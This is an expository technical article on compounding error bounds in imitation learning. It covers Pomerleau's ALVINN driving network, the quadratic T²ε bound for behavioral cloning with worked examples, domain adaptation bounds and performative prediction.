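# Compounding Error Bounds for Policies That Change the States They Meet

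## Learned policies and the states they bring about

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The expert may be a person driving a car, or a slower program that plans well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation among the applications of imitation learning.

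When a program makes a sequence of decisions, each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. A program that copies an expert well in situations the expert met can make one mistake, reach a situation the expert never met, and do worse there. Researchers call the result compounding error. An error bound is a theorem that limits this error, usually by relating the harm over a whole run to the rate of mistakes in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the length of the run. Later theorems, under other assumptions, show no growth, linear growth, or exponential growth. Engineers encountered the problem before any of these theorems were proved, in an early neural network for driving.

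### The ALVINN driving network

Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. A neural network is a program with many weights that training adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. ALVINN's input included a 30-by-32-pixel camera image of the road, and its output was a steering direction for the Navlab, a modified Chevy van.

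Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a driving network on 1,200 computer-generated road images, without a human teacher, although later papers often cite the report as the start of learning to drive from a human. The program that drew the images varied nearly 200 parameters, including the vehicle's position relative to the road centre, so the training set contained views from a badly placed vehicle together with the turn that would correct its position. The trained network drove the Navlab at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on real images while a person drove, but cautioned that "the network must not solely be shown examples of accurate driving" and would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

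The human-taught version followed soon after, in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drives for about five minutes while the network learns to predict the person's current steering direction from each new camera image. Because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, the recordings contain almost no images from a van pointed at the verge, and almost no steering that would bring it back. The network needs those examples because it will sometimes stray when it drives by itself.

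A driver could swerve on purpose to give the network examples of recovering from mistakes. Pomerleau (1992) rejected this method in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*. Somebody would have to switch learning off as the van swerved out and on again as it came back, or the network would learn to swerve out as well. The driver would also have to repeat the swerves in many different settings, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

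Pomerleau made the missing views in software instead. Each camera image yielded 14 more, in which the van appeared to sit elsewhere on the road. The version in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* has seven shifts to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, up to 1.75 metres from the van's true position. Each shifted view also needed its own steering direction, since the driver's was right only for the original. The rule in the 1992 thesis is to find the point on the road that the van would reach in two or three seconds on the driver's present course, then choose the arc that leads to that point from the shifted position.

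The thesis also reports a road test in which three networks learned from one 150-metre stretch of a bicycle path, which ended in a long right turn. Each then drove a different 100-metre stretch at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on raw camera images soon drove off the right side. The network trained with shifted images followed the whole stretch, on average 28.9 cm to the right of centre. For the third network, Pomerleau added a buffer of earlier images so that the most recent ones could not dominate training, and the average fell to 2.7 cm.

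Pomerleau attributed the raw-image network's failure to the right turn at the end of its training, which had biased it towards turning right. Training on more varied images fixed the problem, but this is weaker evidence about recovery than it seems, because the network could have failed from seeing too few examples of recovery or too many right turns.

Shifting an image leaves an empty strip at one edge, and the first method of filling it smeared the painted lane lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it. Images from the real camera have no smear, and the network drove poorly. A more realistic way of filling the strip cut the steering error by 37 percent on 100 test images.

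Pomerleau's remedy required a known camera position, the assumption that the ground was flat, and a workable model of how people steer. These requirements are unusually easy to meet for a car that has strayed a little. A general theory cannot rely on such knowledge, so it starts from more abstract terms.

### States, policies and costs

A state is the situation when the program makes a decision, and an action is one of the things the program can do in that situation. For ALVINN, the camera image serves as the state and a steering direction is the action. An image leaves out much that matters to a driver, but the simpler theorems don't account for this. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, based on the current state.

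The expert is the policy that the learner imitates, and it need not be optimal. A demonstration is one recorded run of the expert, with its states and actions, and n is the number of demonstrations. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in one run. The human-taught ALVINN could process 25 images per second, so one minute of driving at that rate has a horizon of 1,500.

Behavioral cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It learns the expert's actions from demonstrations alone, using supervised learning, which fits a rule to examples labeled with the right answers. The cloned policy never acts during training, and the learner has no way to get the correct action for a state missing from the demonstrations.

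To compare policies one needs a measure of harm. The cost of an action in a state is a number between 0 and 1, and the total cost of a policy π, written J(π), is the sum of its costs over the T steps of a run, averaged over everything that chance may do. Write π̂ for the learned policy and πᴱ for the expert. The performance gap is then

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ),

the expected total cost of the learned policy minus that of the expert.

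The learner often cannot observe the cost. For example, a recording of a drive contains the steering but no score for it. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) therefore look for bounds that hold for every cost function between 0 and 1, given only how closely the policy mimics the expert. One simple cost function is 1 when the policy's action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. If the expert always picks the same action in the same state, its total cost under this function is zero, and the performance gap is the expected number of disagreements in a run.

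The last definition carries most of the weight in what follows. Run a policy π many times and record which state it is in at step t. The frequencies form the state distribution at step t, written dₜ(π). Only the actions before step t have any influence on it. At step 1 there are none, so every policy has the same distribution there, and differences can begin at step 2. The average over a run is

d(π) = (1/T) × [d₁(π) + d₂(π) + … + d_T(π)].

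d(π) is the distribution of states obtained by running the policy π for T steps and picking one of those steps at random. The total cost J(π) is T times the average cost of π on states drawn from d(π). A policy therefore affects its total cost through both the actions it picks in each state and how often it meets that state.

### Why training and test data differ

The standard guarantees of supervised learning assume that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. This is often reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because mislabelling a cat as a dog has no effect on the next photograph. A low error rate on examples held out of training then predicts a low error rate in use.

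A cloned policy has a per-step error ε, the probability that it disagrees with the expert. Two versions of this quantity are easy to confuse:

- Training, and any test on held-out demonstrations, estimates the probability of disagreement on states from d(πᴱ), the expert's distribution. Here ε has this meaning.
- Use of the policy depends on the probability of disagreement on states from d(π̂), its own distribution. With a cost of 1 per disagreement, the performance gap is exactly T times this probability.

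If the two distributions were the same, the gap would be Tε. A policy that errs on one image in a hundred would make about 15 wrong choices in the 1,500 decisions of the minute of driving. But the learned policy's first mistake can lead to a state that the expert seldom or never visits, where ε does not measure the chance of a second mistake. Holding back more demonstrations for testing does not help measure that chance, since they too come from the expert's distribution.

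In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a policy's action can affect its later inputs. The action can change the world, as when turning the wheel moves the car and changes the next image. It can also become an input directly, when the designer feeds the policy its previous action. In their example, a car approaches a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a policy can score very well in training by repeating the previous action. When deployed, the policy brakes once by mistake, receives "braking" as its previous action, and keeps braking.

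De Haan and colleagues called this fault causal misidentification in 2019, meaning that the policy relies on a by-product of the expert's decision as if it were the cause. Spencer and colleagues argue instead that the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables, and that unlimited data and a rich enough set of policies would remove the fault. They attribute it to limited data or an overly narrow set of policies, made worse by feedback. On either account, the policy does well on recorded driving but fails when it controls the car.

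The usual name for this mismatch in the literature is covariate shift, which means that the frequency of each input changes while the right answer to it stays the same. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still describes the problem as covariate shift between the expert's state distribution in training and the learner's at test time. Covariate shift can also have outside causes, such as snow on a road that the demonstrations show only in summer. The term self-induced distribution shift covers only the difference that the learned policy's own actions cause.

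Ross and colleagues aim to train a policy that has low error on d(π̂). They explain that this is hard because the environment's dynamics are unknown and complex, so one cannot compute d(π̂) and can only sample from it by running the policy. Changing the policy also changes the distribution on which its error counts. This can create poor local minima that trap the search, even if the optimisation problem has none for fixed data. The method Ross and colleagues propose has the expert supply the right action in states that the learner reaches, which behavioral cloning by definition cannot do.

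### Total variation distance

Bounds of this kind depend on how far apart two distributions are, which is commonly measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

Suppose that 80 percent of the road images in training show a straight road and 20 percent show a curve, while in use the shares are 60 and 40 percent. The probability of each outcome differs by 0.2. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, so here it is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

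A policy's error is an event, so its probability can differ between the two distributions by at most the distance between them. A policy that errs on 1 percent of the training images errs on at most 21 percent of the images in use. The rate reaches 21 percent only in the worst case, when the mistakes fall on exactly the images that have become more common.

### A car in its lane

A car with only two states can show how errors build up. At each of T steps, the car is either in its lane or out of it, and every run starts in the lane. The expert would steer back in one step if the car were out of its lane, but the expert never leaves the lane, so no demonstration includes this recovery.

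The learned policy comes from behavioral cloning. While the car is in the lane, the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step, and a wrong action takes the car out of the lane at the next step. Each wrong action costs 1 and each right action costs 0, so the expert's total cost is 0.

The policy has no training data from outside the lane. Once there, it might happen to steer back, or it might keep driving across the field until the run ends. More demonstrations can lower ε, but they cannot determine what the policy does off the lane, since every one of them shows a car in its lane. A bound that holds without further assumptions has to allow for a wrong action at every step off the lane, which is why it grows quadratically.

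In this example, the expert is in the lane at step t with probability 1, so if the learned policy is off the lane at that step with probability 0.1, the total variation distance between dₜ(π̂) and dₜ(πᴱ) is 0.1. The distance is zero at step 1 and ε at step 2.

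## The quadratic bound on behavioral cloning

In the 2000s, most researchers treated imitation as ordinary classification and expected a low error rate to stay low when the policy was used. Syed and Schapire observed in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010) that practitioners used this strategy widely but that it had received very little formal analysis.

Part of that analysis came from language processing. Programs that label the words of a sentence one at a time often use their earlier labels as inputs, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 how badly such a program can perform. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit on how much such mistakes can hurt performance in imitation learning in general, and Syed and Schapire reached a very similar result at the same time.

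### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that every step costs between 0 and 1, that the expert always picks the same action in the same state, and that the learned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε on states from d(πᴱ), the expert's own distribution. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + T²ε.

The learned policy's cost over a run is at most T²ε more than the expert's. The bound holds for any environment, any cost function in that range and any way of training the policy.

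To prove the bound, suppose the expert and the learned policy start in the same state and meet the same random events, such as gusts of wind and traffic. As long as they pick the same actions, they stay in the same states and incur the same costs. The rest of the proof concerns the first step at which their actions differ.

1. Let εₜ be the probability of disagreement at step t, on the states that the expert meets at that step. Since ε is the average of ε₁ to ε_T, these T probabilities add up to Tε.
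2. If the first mistake comes at step t, the learned policy has agreed with the expert at every earlier step and is therefore in the expert's state. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ.
3. From step t to the end there are T − t + 1 steps. The proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at each of these steps where the expert would have paid 0. The extra cost is at most T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
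4. Multiply the chance of a first mistake at each step by the most it can cost, and add:

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ) ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T = T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. The proof doesn't use the learner's own state distribution because it treats every step after the policy leaves the expert's path as a failure.

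Syed and Schapire prove the same inequality by dividing whole runs into good ones, where the two policies agree at every step, and bad ones, where they disagree at least once. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so at most a fraction Tε of the expert's runs are bad. A bad run can lose at most T, so the bound is again T · Tε = T²ε.

Syed and Schapire allow the expert to act at random, which Ross and Bagnell do not. A random expert makes the error rate harder to interpret. If the expert tosses a coin in every state between two equally good actions, a policy that always takes one of the two will disagree with the expert's recorded action half the time, yet perform just as well. For a deterministic policy that imitates a randomising expert, they prove a bound of 2√ε T², with rewards between 0 and 1. The square root makes this much weaker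 than T²ε when ε is small.

If the expert is optimal, they can replace this limit with 4εT³. The cubic limit is smaller when ε is under 1/(4T²), which is also the only range where both limits fall below T, the most any policy can lose in T steps. For a run of 100 steps, that means fewer than one disagreement in 40,000 decisions.

### A hundred steps in the lane

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that T = 100, ε = 0.01, and the car never returns to its lane after leaving it, so every later action is also wrong.

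The action at step t is right only if the policy has picked the right action at every step up to and including t, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. The expected number of mistakes in a run is therefore

T − [(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵀ] = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]/ε.

With these numbers, the expected number of wrong actions is 100 − 62.8, or about 37. Around 63 percent of runs contain a mistake, and those runs average 59 wrong actions. If mistakes did not change later states, the expected number would be Tε = 1.

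The theorem's limit in this case is T²ε = 100, which is useless because the total cost of a 100-step run cannot exceed 100 whatever the policy does. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/T. For the minute of driving with 1,500 decisions, that means fewer than one disagreement in 1,500. Using the theorem to guarantee at most 15 wrong choices in that minute requires an error rate of one in 150,000, whereas one in a hundred would be enough if errors did not spread.

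### Tasks that reach the bound

A cleverer proof cannot replace T² with something smaller unless it assumes more, because some tasks do reach T²ε. Ross and colleagues report an example from Ross and Bagnell in which the cloned policy's total cost is

(1 − εT) J(πᴱ) + T²ε.

In other words, a run costs T with probability εT, and otherwise it costs what the expert's run would.

A policy can incur this cost at a fork in the road. The driver chooses an exit at the first step, and the wrong exit leads to a road where every step costs 1 and there is no way back. Suppose that T = 100 and that the policy takes the wrong exit in 10 percent of runs but drives perfectly on the right road. On held-out demonstrations it gets 10 percent of first decisions wrong and none of the other 99, so ε = 0.1/100 = 0.001. Its average extra cost is 10 percent of 100, or 10, which equals T²ε. At low error rates, the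 car in its lane incurs about half the extra cost the bound allows, because its first mistakes are spread over the whole run and the late ones affect few steps.

Kääriäinen's result concerns a sequence of binary labels, each of which depends on the one before. A classifier learns to predict the next label from the true previous label and reaches an error rate of ε. In use it receives its own previous prediction instead. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, state the theorem: for some problems of this kind, the expected number of wrong labels in a sequence of length T is

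T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula arises when every true label repeats the one before it and the classifier copies its previous label, except that with probability ε it switches to the other one. After a wrong switch, the labels stay wrong until another accidental switch corrects them. The probability of a wrong label at step t is then [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ]/2, and summing this over T steps gives the formula. The formula also describes the car in its lane if the car, once outside, steers back by chance with probability ε at each step.

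Daumé and colleagues give T/2 as the approximate number of errors when ε is small or T is large. This is right for a long enough sequence, where the classifier does no better than a coin toss, but wrong for a small ε at a fixed length, because the number of errors then shrinks towards zero as ε does. Ross and colleagues give the correct order for that case, T²ε, and a closer approximation is εT(T + 1)/2.

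The table gives the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps.

| Per-step error ε | If mistakes did not spread (Tε) | Binary labels | Car that never returns | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the lowest error rate, doubling the run to 200 steps raises the car's expected mistakes from 0.50 to 2.0. This fourfold increase matches the quadratic growth in the theorem. At the highest error rate, the growth is slower because most runs fail well before the end.

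A labelling program can keep mistakes from spreading by predicting each label from the sentence alone and ignoring its earlier labels. Daumé and colleagues point out that the program can then no longer use any feature that links neighbouring labels. A driver cannot remove the effect of its earlier actions in this way, because the next camera image always depends on the steering so far.

These examples show how much harm is possible at a given ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the separate question of whether a different algorithm could do better with the same demonstrations, using limits that hold for every algorithm.

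### Tasks with no fixed end

Many tasks have no natural last step. Theorists often handle them by discounting later costs, multiplying the cost at step t, counting from zero, by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, carried the quadratic bound over to this setting. They compare distributions instead of looking for the first mistake. Here ε is the probability of disagreement averaged over the expert's discounted state distribution, which gives early states more weight. For two deterministic policies and costs between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

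- The total variation distance between the two policies' state distributions is at most γε/(1 − γ), because a disagreement can push the policies apart at every later step.
- The policies can also pick different actions in the same state, which adds at most ε. The distance between their distributions of states and actions together is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ).
- The total discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost over states and actions, and two such averages differ by at most the distance between the distributions.

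Together these give

J(π̂) − J(πᴱ) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)²,

which is T²ε with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. The published bound has an extra factor of 2R, where R is the largest possible reward, since the authors let rewards run from −R to R. It also covers policies that act at random, with ε replaced by the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities.

The square is unavoidable here too. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) describes a task with three states, where a single choice at the start leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step or to one with a reward of −1. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9, and the cloned policy chooses it with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the clone's expected total reward is 9.9 lower than the expert's. The two policies differ only at the start, which has a weight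 of 0.01 in the discounted state distribution, so the average distance between their action probabilities is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.0005/0.01² = 10, close to the true gap of 9.9.

Xu and colleagues state their main theorem using a different measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training with log loss reduces. The theorem's bound depends on the square root of this divergence and is about 295 for the same task. The example therefore shows that the bound in total variation distance is tight, but it does not show that the main theorem's bound is.

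### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The theorem guarantees that the performance gap is at most T²ε. The examples prove that on some tasks the gap is within a constant factor of this bound. Neither result predicts how errors grow on practical tasks such as walking or driving.

Later papers often blur this distinction. *RLIF* (2023), a paper on learning from human interventions, states that naive behavioral cloning "is known to accumulate regret quadratically" in the horizon, as though cloned policies normally behave this way. Foster and colleagues write more carefully that cloning "is thought to incur" a quadratic dependence. In *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), Bagnell calls an order of T²ε mistakes "the best we can hope for". That fairly describes what a low ε can guarantee, but a particular policy may do much better.

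The car makes far fewer mistakes if the policy can return to the lane. Suppose T = 100 and ε = 0.01 as before, but the policy steers back with a fixed probability at each step outside the lane. It averages 0.99 mistakes per run if that probability is 1, 1.9 if it is 0.5, and 8.4 if it is 0.1, compared with 37 if it never returns. All four policies have the same error rate on the expert's states.

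Being able to steer back also changes how mistakes grow with the horizon. When the chance of steering back, r, is much larger than ε, the expected number of mistakes in a long run is close to Tε/r, so a run twice as long has about twice as many mistakes. The average number of steps the car spends outside its lane each time it leaves is 1/r. In a side note, Bagnell makes the general point that T in the bound is best understood as how long one mistake can propagate, which may be far shorter than the number of decisions in a run. Recoverability, which is how much a mistake hurts performance when the expert takes over afterwards, matters in a similar way for methods that train on the learner's own states.

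Experiments confirm that errors compound, but they provide less evidence about the rate. Bagnell describes a cloned policy that steered a car in a racing video game. The car fell off the track three or four times a lap, and it kept falling off several times a lap however much training data the policy had. Neither overfitting nor too simple a model explained the failures, because the policy's error on held-out data was close to its training error and a linear predictor was good enough for the task. This is strong evidence that held-out error can fail to reveal compounding, but it cannot show quadratic growth, since Bagnell does not compare runs of different lengths.

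Xu and colleagues varied the effective horizon on three simulated locomotion tasks, with three expert demonstrations each. As the horizon grew, cloning fell behind a method that also trains in the simulator, which fits their theory. With many demonstrations, however, the cloned policy's errors became very small and cloning was competitive again. The quadratic factor multiplies ε, so it may matter little in practice when ε is close to zero.

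*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examines when errors build up in policies that round continuous actions, such as motor commands, to a finite set of values. The rounding adds a small error at every step. The effect stays limited if the system is stable enough that small disturbances die out without correction, but otherwise the deviations can accumulate without limit.

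Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studies robots whose policy outputs a target position, which a separate controller turns into motor force. The controller's stiffness setting determines how hard it pulls towards the target, and its damping setting determines how strongly it resists motion. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on the policy's validation loss multiplied by an amplification factor that comes from these settings. Choosing the settings that give the lowest validation loss can therefore be a mistake. Soft, heavily damped settings have the tightest bound and stiff, lightly damped ones have the loosest, while the ranking of the other combinations depends on the robot. The analysis assumes that action errors at different steps are independent, so it accounts for how a robot's mechanics magnify errors, but not for how a policy gets worse in states that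 its demonstrations never covered.

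## Why bounds for a fixed target distribution do not settle the case

When Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic bound in 2010, learning theory already had general bounds for predictors that train on one distribution and are used on another, a problem called domain adaptation. These bounds hold for a cloned policy, which trains on the expert's states and acts in the states it reaches itself. But they cannot guarantee its performance in advance, because they assume that the target distribution stays the same whichever predictor the learner picks.

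### A bound for a fixed target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, built on results that they had begun to publish in 2006. One of their examples is a spam filter that trains on the mail of current users and then has to work for a new user, who has not yet marked any messages as spam. The current users' mail is the source distribution, and the new user's mail is the target distribution. For every predictor h that the learner can choose,

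target error of h ≤ source error of h + Δ + λ.

The source error is the share of wrong answers on the source distribution, which labelled data can estimate.

Δ uses the available predictors to measure how much the source and target distributions differ. Any two predictors disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples, and Δ is the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of predictors. It never exceeds the total variation distance, which is impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If the set of predictors is not too complex, Δ can be estimated from only unlabelled examples of both distributions, by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

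λ is the combined source and target error of the best single predictor for both. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of mail as everyone else but disagrees with them about newsletters, which make up 30 percent of it. Then Δ is 0, but every filter misjudges each newsletter for one side or the other, so λ is at least 0.3. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that bringing the two samples closer together may not help when no predictor does well on both.

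The proof compares h with that best joint predictor, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most Δ more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus Δ plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

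Δ and λ are the same for every predictor the learner might choose, so reducing the source error reduces the bound on the target error by the same amount. This is why it makes sense to train on source data.

### The learner's states as the target

For a cloned policy, the source is d(πᴱ), the expert's state distribution, and the target is d(π̂), the learner's own. The right label in each state is the expert's action, so the source error is ε. A problem is realizable if the expert's policy is among those the learner can represent, and misspecified if it is not. In a realizable problem with a deterministic expert, λ is 0, because the expert's own policy makes no errors on either distribution. The bound becomes

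error on the learner's own states ≤ ε + Δ.

This bound holds for any finished policy, and it can be very accurate. For the earlier car, which makes a wrong turn with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps and never returns to its lane, the total variation distance between its states and the expert's is 0.366. Using that distance in place of Δ gives an upper bound of 37.6 on the expected number of wrong actions, and the true value is 37.2. If the car instead steers back one step after each mistake, the distance is 0.0098, and the bound is 1.98 wrong actions against a true value of 0.99.

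Both cars have the same ε on the same demonstrations, so an engineer cannot tell from held-out demonstrations which distance applies. That would take states from the target distribution. The new user's mail exists before the filter does, but the learner's states don't exist until the policy runs. The engineer can run the policy in a simulator or on a closed test track and then estimate Δ without asking the expert anything, but by then the policy could already have failed.

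The estimate also stops being valid when the policy changes. Each candidate policy has its own state distribution and so its own Δ, so a lower source error no longer implies a smaller upper bound on the target error. For example, the car that errs at 1 percent of steps and steers straight back makes about one wrong choice over 100 steps. A car that errs at only 0.5 percent but never steers back has half the error on held-out demonstrations, yet makes about 22 wrong choices over the same 100 steps.

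Ben-David and colleagues also treat the case where the learner has a few labelled target examples and minimises a weighted mix of source and target error. The best weight depends on the divergence and on the sizes of the two samples. In imitation, labelled target examples would be the expert's actions in states that the learner reached. Those states come from the current policy's distribution, and retraining on the examples produces a new policy whose distribution may differ.

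### How far the states can drift

One can bound the distance between the two state distributions from ε alone, without running the policy. The argument pairs the learner's runs with the expert's, as in the proof of the T²ε theorem, so that the two are in the same state at step t unless they have already disagreed. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses the same pairing to analyse policies that can stop partway through a run.

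The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the probability that paired draws from them differ. With εₜ again for the probability of disagreement at step t, the distance at that step is therefore at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ₋₁.

The distance between d(π̂) and d(πᴱ) is at most the average of these limits over the T steps. In that average, a disagreement at step t counts once for each of the T − t steps that follow it, which is never more than T − 1. Since ε₁ to ε_T add up to Tε,

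distance between d(π̂) and d(πᴱ) ≤ (1/T) × (T − 1) × Tε = (T − 1)ε.

This is the drift lemma, by which the states can drift apart by at most about T times the per-step error. Xu and colleagues used the discounted version, a bound of γε/(1 − γ), where γ/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon minus one.

Putting the lemma into the fixed-target bound, with λ = 0, gives an error rate on the learner's own states of at most ε + (T − 1)ε = Tε. Over T steps, the expected number of disagreements is at most

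T × Tε = T²ε.

The domain adaptation argument gives exactly the same bound as the direct proof. The simpler bound that Ben-David and colleagues state first contains twice the total variation distance and gives a result just under 2T²ε. In a misspecified problem, λ can be above 0, which adds at most Tλ to the bound.

For the minute of driving with 1,500 decisions, an error rate of one in 10,000 means the distance is at most 0.15. Once ε reaches 1/(T − 1), the lemma's bound is 1, which holds for any two distributions. Adaptation theory can improve on T²ε only with a smaller Δ than the lemma gives, and getting one requires either states the learner visits or some knowledge of how the environment responds.

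### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A distribution map assigns to each model θ a target distribution D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on D(θ).

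A policy fits this description, with π as the model and d(π) as the distribution it produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic theory assumes the environment reacts to each model as if nobody had deployed one before. This assumption is reasonable for a policy if every run starts afresh.

A model can be good in this setting in two ways. It is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each judged on its own data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is easier to check because it involves only one model's distribution. Certifying that a model is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would produce.

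Perdomo and colleagues use a coin to show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one. A signal X is either 1 or −1, the model assigns heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + bX + sθX. The signal's own effect on the coin is b, and s is the strength of the prediction's effect. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = b/(1 − s) and the optimal one has θ = b/(1 − 2s).

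With b = 0.1 and s = 0.3, these are 0.143 and 0.25. When the signal is 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 64.3 percent, and heads comes up that often. The optimal model predicts 75 percent, but heads comes up only 67.5 percent of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because its more extreme predictions make the coin easier to predict.

In a realizable imitation problem with a deterministic expert, stability and optimality coincide if the loss counts disagreements. The expert's policy would make no errors on the states that a stable policy visits, so the stable policy makes none there either and behaves exactly as the expert would. In a misspecified problem, a policy can be stable without being the best available.

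### When retraining settles

A common response to shifting data is to deploy a model, collect the data it produces, fit a new model to them and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- The sensitivity s is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. They measure this in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
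- The smoothness β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- The strong convexity m is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around any point.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ = sβ/m, so the process converges when ρ is below 1. In the coin example, each round replaces θ with b + sθ. If θ starts at 0, the first three rounds give 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and later rounds approach 0.143.

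If the loss also changes with the data at a rate of at most L, every stable model lies within 2Ls/m of every optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that the two can be far apart outside such conditions. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is zθ and the data z have mean a₁θ + a₀. The best θ is −a₀/(2a₁). Retraining by small gradient steps can settle only at −a₀/a₁, which is twice the best θ and has an expected loss no better than at θ = 0. Full retraining can alternate between θ = 1 and θ = −1 forever.

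Retraining can also fail because no stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise. If a model predicts 0, every outcome is 1. Retraining on those outcomes gives a model that predicts 1, and every outcome is then 0.

Even where a stable model exists, finding it can be intractable. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that this is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The problem becomes hard just past the convergence threshold. Finding a stable model to within an error of η is already hard in some cases where ρ is at most 1 + 68η, even with a quadratic loss and a linear response.

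Choosing at random among several models avoids this obstacle. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a uniform random choice among all the models produced by a no-regret learner is approximately stable, whatever the distribution map. A learner has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The remaining instability is at most the total regret divided by the number of rounds.

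For strongly convex losses, one such learner retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example with no stable model, this learner starts at 0, then predicts 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching the optimal prediction of ½. Dataset aggregation, the imitation method that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2011, also retrains on all past data.

The 2020 convergence theorem is of little use for policies with long horizons. Let θ be the probability that the car leaves its lane at each step, never to return, and suppose the two states are one unit apart. Over T steps, raising θ slightly from zero moves the average state by about (T − 1)/2 times the increase in θ, so the sensitivity for 100 steps is at least 49.5. Since β is never smaller than m, ρ is also at least 49.5, and the theorem does not apply, though retraining might still work.

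Farina and Perdomo's result has no such limit on sensitivity, but it needs labels for the data each model produces. A bank gets its labels by waiting to see who defaults. In imitation, the labels are the expert's actions in the states the learner reached. Behavioral cloning cannot get these labels, so it cannot reach a stable policy by retraining.

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this case with a share α of each round's data coming from an outside source that may drift, while the rest responds to the model. If α is constant, the factor ρ becomes (1 − α)ρ. With ρ = 1.25, the 2020 theorem gives no guarantee, but if 30 percent of the data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.875.

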